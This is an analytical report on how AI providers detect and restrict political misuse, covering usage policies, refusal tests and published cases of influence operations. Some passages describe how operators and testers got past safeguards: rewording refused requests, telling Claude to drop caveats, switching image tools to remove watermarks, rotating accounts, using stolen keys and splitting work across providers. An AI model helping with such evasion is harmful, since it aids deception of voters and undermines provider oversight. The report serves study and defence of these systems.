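Account monitoring is best at finding large, automated campaigns that depend on a model for most of their work. It is much worse at finding harm that takes only a few requests. In an afternoon, someone might compile a file meant to intimidate one official, or forge a memo to release two days before a vote, without leaving a pattern for monitoring to detect.

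A front organisation, meaning a body that presents itself as independent while serving a hidden sponsor, is also hard to detect because its requests don't show who funds it. It may have real staff, publish under its own name and ask for leaflets and briefings like any other pressure group. A campaign that pays real people to post what the model writes is hard to detect for a similar reason, because its requests don't show the payments. In both cases, the record would look honest however long the provider kept it.

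Customers can also divide the work between providers. If the firm buys its arguments from one provider and its translations from another, and writes its personas by hand, neither provider has enough information to recognise the campaign. Buying through other companies' apps can have much the same effect.

Even when the evidence builds up, it may come too late. The S-1 warns that identifying and acting on violations can take time, and that some users return through replacement accounts, EconoTimes reports. A replacement account has no history, so the provider has to gather evidence again unless it can link the account to the old one. A two-week delay is tolerable for a fraud that runs all year, but a political campaign may need only the two weeks before the election.

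The operations that providers catch are a poor guide to the ones they miss. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 threat report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. A careful operator with one small account is unlikely to appear in such a report.

### The cost in privacy

To judge an account by its history, a provider has to keep a record of it, which in politics includes what people think about candidates and whom they are investigating. Wybitul warns that tying real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic uses such a tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), to study patterns across millions of conversations, and the October figures came from it. Such a tool can show how common a type of misuse is without anyone reading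 a particular person's chats. But to ban an account, somebody has to connect the pattern to a customer and, for the decision to be fair, check what that customer wrote.

If employees reviewed every flag in the first row of the table, false alarms would lead them to read about 100 innocent conversations for each real violation. Restricting the search to elections lowers this to about one innocent conversation for every two violations. But the provider first has to sort all one million conversations by subject to find the 5,100 about elections. It then looks more closely at the chats of people who talked about voting.

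The burden also falls unevenly. An anti-corruption group in a hostile country may pay with a foreign card, hide its location and open accounts under pseudonyms, which a provider might treat as signs of an influence operation. Its conversations may contain a leaked contract or the name of the official who leaked it. If the provider deletes all customers' conversations after a day, a thief or a court can obtain much less. But the provider would also lose evidence against the marketing firm, which takes weeks to build up, and it can't shorten the period for the group alone without first being able to tell the group from the firm.

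## What do the providers forbid in politics, and how well do their models refuse?

A provider that can't tell the voting-rights group from the marketing firm has to write rules for both. It can forbid an activity, such as sending campaign messages in bulk, which stops both if they obey. Or it can forbid deception, which leaves the group free to campaign but means the provider has to find out who is lying. Anthropic began by banning the activity and has since moved almost entirely to rules against deception, while OpenAI uses both kinds of rule.

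### How Anthropic gave up its blanket ban

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its models for political campaigning, advocacy or lobbying. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced a single set of rules for businesses and individuals. From June 2024, nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, to ask for votes or donations, or to lobby officials. Read literally, this ban covered both the nurse who wants to warn her neighbours about the clinic under her own name and the contractor with 300 invented patients.

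Users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). So from September 2025 the company allowed honest campaigning and lobbying, but still banned one ordinary campaign activity, "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 drops that ban too, as Rijo found by comparing the two texts.

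So the voting-rights group may now ask Claude to sort 40,000 voter records to find people who seldom vote. The remaining limits concern the data and the purpose. Customers may not break privacy law, collect non-public contact details without permission, or use biometric data to infer someone's political opinions. They also may not compile profiles of people from several sources and sell or share them without those people's consent, but this ban applies only if the profiles serve another use that the policy prohibits. No clause names deceptive targeting. If someone sorts the same records to send occasional voters a false election date, the relevant rule is the one against suppressing turnout through deception or intimidation.

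Anthropic similarly forbids compiling a dossier like the one on the procurement officer in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm its subject. An anti-corruption group has no such aim and the contractor does, but both would upload the same property records.

The November version also puts the rules on fake accounts and hidden sponsors into one section, on deceptive campaigns and artificial activity. It covers invented people and media outlets, concealed sponsorship, and networks of supposedly independent sites that publish for one source. Misleading people about how widely a view is held is itself a violation, and this rule covers the 300 patients. The section also forbids building or selling tools for such campaigns, so a vendor like the one in Malaysia would break the rules even if its clients did all the posting. Another new clause bars customers from planting misleading websites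 for search engines and AI systems to draw on.

One change, however, loosened the rules. Until November, anyone who used Claude to generate and automatically publish articles had to have a person review them and disclose the use of AI. Rijo reports that such publishing is no longer on the list of high-risk uses. A site that hides its sponsor is still forbidden, but the provider can no longer act against it on the simpler ground that it skipped human review or disclosure.

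Anthropic has also changed its enforcement clause, which used to say that the company might act if it learned of a violation and now says that it might act if it suspects one. This makes sense for a company that relies on rules against deception, because it will seldom have proof. To prove that the residents are invented, Anthropic would have to look for them in the district, and the vote might be over before it finished. But honest customers with unusual accounts, such as an anti-corruption group in a hostile country, can also look suspicious. The new text does add warnings and limits to the possible penalties, and it states that a blocked answer is not in itself a sign of a violation.

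### What OpenAI forbids

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from taking part). OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions apply to everyone, including people with no connection to a campaign. The company allows what it calls human-directed work, such as internal briefings, data analysis, and speeches or scripts that a person will deliver.

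The table applies the two companies' written rules to some typical uses.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speech for a candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hundreds of emails for a ballot measure, under the sender's own name | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Choosing which voters get which campaign message | Allowed, within the limits on personal data | Forbidden |
| Chatbot that canvasses voters for a candidate | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI | Forbidden |
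| Letters urging a regulator to change a rule | Allowed if honest about the senders | Forbidden if they count as lobbying |
| Posts by invented residents | Forbidden | Forbidden |

OpenAI's rule can treat the same group differently depending on what its messages say. A voting-rights group that texts people a reminder of the election date takes no side, so it isn't campaigning by OpenAI's definition. If a measure to restore former prisoners' voting rights goes on the ballot and the group texts the same people to support it, the group is campaigning. OpenAI forbids segmented campaign messages even when a human reviews them.

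The rules on lobbying are less clear, because OpenAI's page on campaigning doesn't define the term. An anti-corruption group that asks a model to write a letter to a regulator could reasonably wonder whether this would break the rules. A community group that wants a leaflet translated into Vietnamese could wonder too, because OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists translation among the things campaigns may do, while the campaigning page forbids workflows that create or adapt messages at scale.

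OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions after reviewing who they are, what they plan to do and which safeguards they will use. A reform group could in principle ask for such an exemption, though the only example in the policy is national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's election statement is mostly about giving voters reliable information. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, it emphasizes links to official resources, and answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, come with sources. These measures help someone who wants to know where to vote, but they don't clarify what a campaign may ask Gemini to write.

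xAI published the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, including a list of disallowed activities. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the list covered nuclear bombs and child pornography but not election disinformation. Such a list is not the same thing as a usage policy, which binds the customer. But it is what the model has in front of it when a request comes in, and when the Brennan Center asked Grok for help with fake evidence of election fraud, Grok replied that election disinformation wasn't on the list.

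In April 2026, Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, refused to produce an image of a fake executive order on mail voting, but in October it produced one.

### Forbidding the activity or forbidding the deception

OpenAI says it restricts campaigns to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Its earlier reason, quoted by Mozilla Foundation researchers, was that it didn't yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since partly answered that question. Talking to a model moved opinion substantially, but information about the individual added very little. On that evidence, OpenAI has a better case for banning chatbots that canvass voters than for banning messages tailored to groups of voters.

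A ban on the activity also covers harm done without deceiving people about the sender. A campaign that openly runs a very persuasive chatbot can still spread false claims that nobody has checked, and a rich campaign can reach far more people with it than a poor one. Anthropic's rules prohibit false information in politics but don't limit how many people a campaign can reach.

It also spares the provider some political judgements. To apply a rule against misleading claims about candidates and policies, the provider has to decide what is misleading, and the two sides in an election will rarely agree. Deciding whether a text asks people to vote for a ballot measure is much easier. Fake personas are also easier to judge, since whether a resident exists is a question of fact, though the provider may not be able to check.

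The main argument for forbidding only deception is that the harm comes from inventing the 300 patients, not from their arguments for keeping the clinic open. A rule against inventing people still lets everyone argue for any cause. Reform groups have the most to gain from this because they tend to have few staff, and AI lets them write more than their staff could alone.

OpenAI's exception for human-directed work helps small groups less than large ones. A party with 500 canvassers can give each of them a script that ChatGPT helped to write. A group with four volunteers can do the same, but it is not allowed to use ChatGPT to write the mass texts that would let it reach as many people.

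A rule against deception is hard to enforce because the evidence of a violation usually lies outside the conversation. OpenAI's ban on *scaled* campaign messaging is hard to enforce too. A model can recognise a fundraising email, but a single request for one doesn't reveal how many people will get it. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, which relies on their honesty.

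Enforcement of the older, broader ban was patchy. In 2023 Futurism covered a case involving political use that Semafor described as the first known instance of OpenAI policing how another company advertised OpenAI's technology. OpenAI was still developing a classifier to help with enforcement. The Mozilla researchers produced personalised campaign ads for a US election in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT today, but it shows that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from the written rule.

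The marketing firm breaks both companies' rules, but either provider still has to catch it. A ban on the activity adds a second ground for removing the firm. If the firm is promoting a candidate, OpenAI can close the account over several hundred campaign posts without showing that the residents are invented. If the firm posts only about the clinic and names no candidate, party or ballot measure, OpenAI can't use that ground unless it treats the posts as lobbying. Meanwhile, the voting-rights group is certain to lose its texts. That looks like a poor trade for a provider that monitors accounts well, and a better one for a provider that doesn't or that mainly worries about honest mass persuasion.

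### Anthropic's own refusal tests

A policy binds the customer but doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to a request. Anthropic's April 2026 test used 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, based on how people talk to Claude about elections. The harmful requests included attempts to generate election misinformation, and the legitimate ones included requests for campaign content and material to encourage civic participation. The test scored responses to both kinds, so a model that refused everything would have got half of them wrong.

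Opus 4.7's perfect score and Sonnet 4.6's 99.8% (all but one request) are very good results, but 300 harmful prompts are too few to rule out occasional failures. By the usual statistical rule, a model with no failures in 300 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, so an operator who sends thousands of requests could still get some answers.

The models responded appropriately less often in the simulated influence operations (94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6), and a real operator can start again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 46% of the time, and at 10% the figure would be 65%. These figures are likely too high, because a model that refuses a scenario once will probably refuse it again. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations it ran or how serious the failures were, which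 could range from a paragraph of mildly useful advice to a finished set of personas.

The models would have more protection in use than they had in the test, because Anthropic adds monitoring and its own standing instructions when it deploys them. An account that failed nine times before succeeding would also leave a record of those attempts.

It is harder to say whether the prompts resemble real misuse. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, so its prompts may be more realistic than an outsider's. But the people who talk to Claude about elections are overwhelmingly ordinary voters, and a covert operator has good reason not to sound like someone asking for election misinformation. The testers sort prompts by how harmful they look, so they would put the marketing firm's request for good arguments in the legitimate half and count helping the firm as the right response. A perfect score means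 the model recognises requests that look harmful to Anthropic. Anthropic has also worked with outside specialists to look for weaknesses in its election safeguards, which may turn up tactics its own staff would miss.

The scores also depend on the rules in force. In April, Anthropic still banned personalised targeting, so if the test included a request to sort voters by their individual profiles, the correct response was to refuse. After 12 November, refusing that request would usually be a mistake. For the same reason, a score from Anthropic can't be compared with one from OpenAI, which has its own rules. For example, Claude would be right to write 200 emails for a ballot measure, but ChatGPT should decline.

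A model could also score well on average and still be more reluctant to help one party than the other. Anthropic checks for bias separately, using prompts that express views from across the political spectrum, and reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It has published the dataset and method so others can repeat the evaluation.

### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center tested several companies' products from outside between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the researchers put false claims to six chatbots, using the profiles and social media posts of people who deny election results. These included claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected the claims, even when the researchers pressed the point.

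This surprised Norden, who co-wrote the study and had expected the chatbots to give in to users who sounded sympathetic to the theories. The chatbots were less reliable on details, and half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down.

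The chatbots also had the advantage that people have been debunking these theories for years. Norden concedes that a claim invented during the count would be harder for them, though he expects most new rumours to repeat old themes.

Chatbots that reject a false claim in conversation may still help someone spread it. The researchers asked chatbots how to make content on the same themes as convincing as possible, and all of them gave advice. Most refused only when asked for a hundred ready-made prompts for generating fake evidence. Grok wrote them but warned that some of the results could lead to civil unrest. In a later run, it wrote the prompts again and no longer mentioned its list of disallowed activities.

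With those prompts, every image, video and audio tool in the study produced convincing fakes. The fakes included a picture of someone pushing a pile of postal votes into a drop box, a government memo claiming that millions of registered voters had no right to vote, and an invented raid on volunteers registering voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise such fakes as AI-generated, even when they had made the images themselves.

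The researchers got around some refusals by switching tools. One version of ChatGPT would produce a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it as fictional, and refused to remove the watermark. A faster version of ChatGPT removed it on request. Runway, an image and video generator, drew the requested scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did.

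In October the centre reran its image prompts. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind six image generators. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI now made the executive order it had refused in April, though with some garbled text. ChatGPT had improved, as its fast version turned the Homeland Security memo into a cartoon and its slower version refused. That fits OpenAI's announcement on 20 October that requests for pictures of election interference would produce stylised illustrations instead of realistic photographs.

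These failures differ from the problem of reading intent, because a provider can learn most of what it needs to know from a request for a photograph of ballot fraud that never happened. OpenAI largely fixed the image problem within months without checking who its users were. A cartoon is still useful to a satirist or a teacher, but much less useful as forged evidence. No similar fix would work for the marketing firm's text, because making a good argument harmless would also make it useless to the voting-rights group.

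The study has gaps. Norden says that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often. The researchers tested for harmful output without a matching set of legitimate requests, so a tool that refused every request for a picture of a polling station would have done very well. They also did not measure whether the fakes would reach voters or fool them. The products changed noticeably between April and October, so the results describe particular versions, some of which people no longer use.

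## What do the cases of banned accounts show?

The main public evidence of what real operators ask for, and how providers catch them, is the threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish after banning accounts. Refusal tests use requests written by testers. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes nine influence operations and, separately, a series of break-ins at political organisations. OpenAI published reports on influence operations in February, June, August and October.

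Both companies use the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation spread. In Category One, the material stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, the operation has more outlets, but there is no sign that real audiences took up its material. In Category Three, there is some sign that they did. Category Four usually means that established media carried the material, and Category Five usually means that a prominent person responded to it. Category Six is for operations that provoke a policy response or something equally serious.

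### Firms with ordinary clients

According to Anthropic, the Malaysian platform that posed as a counter-disinformation service had clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators advertised it in their documents as "military-grade". It covered all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Claude wrote the dashboards for running the platform's roughly 1,000 fake accounts, which let users set how many artificial views each politician should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Claude also rewrote articles for an invented news site, Malaysia Pulse. Some came from Russian and Chinese state media, and the operators removed the attribution to pass them off as Malaysian reporting.

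Claude refused several requests. It recognised one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operators negotiated milder wording and continued building the platform. Anthropic's internal detection systems eventually found the account. The news site's domain dated from 10 May 2026, so the site had existed for less than four months, though the rest of the platform may have been older. The operators had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic classified the operation as Category Two.

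LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used a single Claude account to fill about 70 news sites that posed as independent local newsrooms, with invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The agency's software sent Claude genuine news stories and got back versions slanted for a particular country, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic concluded that the agency worked for whoever paid, but couldn't identify the customers. Most of the 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo supported that country's government.

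Much of the evidence that exposed this network came from outside the conversations with Claude. The sites shared hosting, and the agency had registered their domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region, and does not mention any refusals in its report on the case. The company rates the network Category Two and says it acted early, before the network could build an audience. But most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025 and the ban came in December at the earliest, so the agency had at least four months to find readers.

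In Kenya, one person who also traded as "Elkins Marketer" had Claude write posts for X in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition alliance was breaking up ahead of the 2027 election. The operator had already decided on the message and mostly wanted volume and a natural tone from Claude, and used the same template word for word to advertise shops. Anthropic mentions no refusals here either. It found the account after OpenAI shared a tip about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform. The posts did not spread beyond a cluster of fake accounts and local influencers, which put the campaign in Category One.

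These cases are the closest published matches to the marketing firm with several hundred invented residents. If a provider had asked what each customer did for a living, it would have found a technology company, an advertising agency and a marketer. OpenAI (2025) described an earlier example of the same pattern, an operation called "Stop News" whose accounts also made advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling. The operation had come back after OpenAI disrupted it the year before.

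### Partisans, exiles and a hacktivist

A lone operator in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, worked without a client, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to make fake news in favour of the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator used a program with "fake_news" in its name to request 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about a hundred runs. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake," turned the text into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy.

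As far as the published account shows, this operator gave Claude no cover story, and Claude refused none of its requests. Anthropic found the accounts through its own investigations, saw no sign that the party had directed or paid for the work, and expects the operator to try again. It assigned Category Three because matching videos appeared on several Bangladeshi channels, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels, so the rating seems high.

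A second opposition case involved the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exile movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the operators worked for the Council's media outlets. They had an AI agent built on Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was him, and used it to talk politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to him. The operators also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological files on dozens of people.

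Anthropic also found this case through its own investigations, and again mentions no refusals. It chose Category Two because the movement's own media and supporting accounts distributed the material. That rating is based on audience, which is a poor guide to the harm here. A file listing someone's politics and past arrests could endanger them if the Iranian authorities got it, even if few people ever read it.

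Both groups may well have had real grievances. The exiles oppose a government that arrests its critics, and the Bangladeshi operator's party had been driven from office. If they had campaigned under their own names, their work would have been ordinary opposition politics. A provider that judged them by their cause would have had to either accept both groups or turn away every honest exile and party member who shares their aims.

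The most damaging case may be one with no Breakout rating, since the scale doesn't apply to break-ins. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. The stolen material included lists of party donors and members, and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built, with Claude's help, a dark-web search engine that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with one political movement.

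Reform organisations publish the names of party donors, but they take them from public filings. They don't publish the medical identifiers of ordinary members or the records of children who applied to a school, so this case differs from their work, even if a campaigner might call both transparency. The hacktivist didn't have to claim an identity, because for a month the requests used access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers and were mixed with those customers' own traffic. Any identity check would therefore have approved the wrong person.

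### Invented experts and journalists

OpenAI's 2026 cases have more to do with institutions that seem respectable. The International Burke Institute described itself as an "expert community" with an address in Israel, and its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute also presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as a specialist on migration.

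ChatGPT had not written those articles. The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, used it to write social media posts and comments promoting the articles, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. OpenAI found the institute by investigating the posts. OpenAI mentions no refusals, and it is hard to see why the model should have refused to promote an article. The website went up in February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI exposed it. Most of the posts got few views, but several Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, and OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences. OpenAI couldn't establish what they knew or how they were connected to the Russian accounts.

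OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes a Russian front with unwitting staff. The front, called the Social Research Center, presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's local employees did original research in good faith. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians apparently ran the centre through an invented woman named Mia Clark and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

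One of those reports described a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts. OpenAI gave the operation its first Category Five rating because a political figure had responded.

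The October report's other case is a group of accounts in Iran whose operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. From July 2025 to October 2026, about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles. NPR identified two of the outlets. One was the community section of the progressive American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post. The other was the UK-based Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to NBC News. Any freelance journalist writing in a second language might ask for the same help, so a model would have had little reason to refuse. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four. It thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for hire but couldn't say which one.

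Some fronts use the names of real groups. An operation that Anthropic ties with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates copied the identity of a Swiss organisation and published human rights reports under it. It also took the name of a real Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, on condition that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in its overview, but says in the case study that it can't confirm the testimony reached its audience.

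To a provider, all of these look much like a small think tank or pressure group, and questioning their staff might not help. If OpenAI had asked a researcher at the Social Research Center who was behind it, the researcher would have given an honest but wrong answer. The Sudanese case shows a further risk to real reform groups, because a provider that reacted to the name alone could have banned the organisation whose identity had been stolen.

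### What gave the operators away

Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with outside tips. One involved the Kenyan marketer, and the other a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to run a local radio station's output and was reported to Anthropic by the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic credits its "internal detections" with two more cases: the Malaysian platform and four accounts that worked for Russian state media. It found the other five through "investigations", which could have started with an automated flag, a lead from an earlier case or an analyst's hunch. These counts are therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifiers work.

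The operators' own words helped investigators a great deal once they were looking. Three accounts working for Iranian state propaganda bodies hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers and job titles in conversation. The Emirati operation kept a master file of instructions for Claude that listed the senior officials who were to receive the work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the operators in China behind a set of posts about American data centres uploaded a document describing how they planned to influence opinion and escape detection. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians in Latin America had used AI to save work and that this had helped to get them caught.

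When an operator uses the model for administrative work, its intent is easier to judge than a single request would suggest. The radio operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write rules for dismissing staff and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, which no honest newsroom needs. But someone who uses the model only to polish articles reveals much less about their intent, and the next Russian team can read OpenAI's report and write its memos elsewhere.

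One company's evidence can also fill gaps in another's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 came from the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. The case is encouraging about cooperation between companies but less so about bans, because the actor had moved from one provider to the other.

A developer may detect misuse only after an election has passed. One of the Russian state-media accounts belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers only activity that the company stopped from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote. The Kenyan marketer, by contrast, lost access well before the 2027 election.

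### What happened after a refusal

Where the threat reports mention refusals, the operator usually tried again in different words. The Malaysian vendor did this, as did the person behind the radio station, who asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to a story based on anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out that a scheme for scoring the station's staff gave weight to their politics, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scheme. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present the claims as confirmed.

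But rewording a refused request doesn't always get the user everything they first asked for. A story about unnamed militants is still propaganda, but it is less likely to get a particular person arrested. OpenAI's models also refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, although the same operators later got plenty of other material from ChatGPT.

The reports probably exaggerate how often persistence works, because an operator who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to investigate and would never become a case study. The cases without any recorded refusals may be more worrying. Claude produced batch after batch of tweets for someone who had said outright that the tweets should pass for spontaneous public comment. Because the user stated this intent in the request, better training or a better classifier could have caught it. Helping the marketing firm was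 a different kind of failure, since the voting-rights group might have asked for the same arguments.

### Who reached real readers

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer | Fake accounts and influencers on X | One |
| Chinese posts on tariffs and technology | Fake accounts on X | One |
| French agency | Its own news sites and fake accounts | Two |
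| Malaysian platform | Fake accounts and its own news site | Two |
| Iranian exile movement | Its own media and supporting accounts | Two |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | Livestreams on three platforms | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Sympathetic channels, mostly on Iranian platforms | Three |
| Emirati operation | About 300 paid accounts | Three |
| Burke Institute | Social media posts and Telegram channels | Three (low end) |
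| Radio operator in the Central African Republic | FM radio and local news outlets | Four |
| Iran's invented journalists | Articles in real publications | Four |
| Russian front in Latin America | Schools, then the Peruvian and Polish press | Five |

The operations that got furthest had persuaded, deceived or taken over somebody who already had an audience. Iran's invented journalists published about 100 articles. The French agency published almost 90 times as many but rated two categories lower. The same Iranian operators also generated comments in bulk, and these rated only Category Two. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that got into real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

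OpenAI's staff have held this view since at least 2024. The company's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that its services had not significantly increased the operators' audiences. Ben Nimmo, then OpenAI's lead investigator of such operations, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help with volume and translation but not with getting material in front of people credibly.

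In the Iranian case, however, AI may have helped with distribution by getting articles past editors. Linvill thinks it made their language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which he believes a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve a few years ago. The Peruvian hoax, by contrast, needed little more than a convincing email address. The people behind it are unreliable witnesses, since OpenAI found that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

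An operation may have a low rating because it had no chance of finding readers, because the provider stopped it before it could find any, or because investigators missed some of them. Anthropic says it stopped several of the operations it reported before they could find readers. The French network is better evidence that some operations had no chance, because it had months and thousands of articles to work with. Anthropic gives no rating for the Russian state-media case, in which some material written with Claude aired on television.

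Anthropic says of hackers that, since AI gives criminals and governments the same capabilities, what mainly distinguishes them is "no longer sophistication but intent." The claim about capabilities holds fairly well for producing propaganda. One person in rural Bangladesh ran a fake-news service with its own scripts, pictures and publishing schedule, and one agency account supplied newsrooms in 20 languages. Investigators can no longer assume that a polished, multilingual campaign has a government behind it.

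Difficulty producing content seldom held propagandists back. A model can't supply a radio station, a state broadcaster or a long relationship with an editor, and the operators who had those still did better than the ones who didn't. Intent also doesn't distinguish the cases very well. As far as Anthropic could find, the French agency had no political aim of its own, and the Kenyan marketer promoted a minister and a shop in the same way. The Bangladeshi operator wanted the Awami League to win, as the party's honest volunteers do, but differed from them in conduct by producing 300 invented news stories.

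### The cases nobody published

This evidence all comes from operators who got caught, and Anthropic doesn't present its cases as typical. Careless operators are bound to be overrepresented, since an operator who names an employer in the chat is easier to catch than one who doesn't. If careful operators write less revealing prompts and choose better outlets, the published cases make detection look easier than it is and influence operations look less far-reaching than they are.

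The companies also decide what to disclose. None of the nine operations Anthropic reported originated in the United States, although the French network targeted American readers. Covert campaigns by American consultants may be rare on Claude, or Anthropic may be worse at recognising them or less willing to name them. Outsiders cannot tell from the report which of these explanations is correct.

OpenAI had a more obvious commercial interest in publicising the two Chinese operations described in its June 2026 report, because it builds data centres and was itself a target. One operation blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other had links to fake accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Neither seems to have gained much of a real audience. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and the company acknowledges that the operators were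 exploiting genuine local concerns. But residents who oppose a data centre may now have to explain that they aren't working for China.

Outsiders can check part of the evidence. They can read the copied articles on the Burke Institute's website, NBC News did its own count of the invented journalists' work, and All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the Central African radio station independently. But outsiders can't check the prompts, and the link to Emirati officials depends heavily on a file of instructions that only Anthropic and the operator have seen.

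The largest gap in the published cases is the lack of information about people who did nothing wrong. Companies use threat reports to present bans they are proud of, so they would never include an anti-corruption group that lost its account because it used a VPN and asked for fifty letters. The case studies also don't include a count of innocent users caught up in a justified ban. When Anthropic removed the organisations behind several of these operations, it may have cut off employees who only wrote advertisements for shops.

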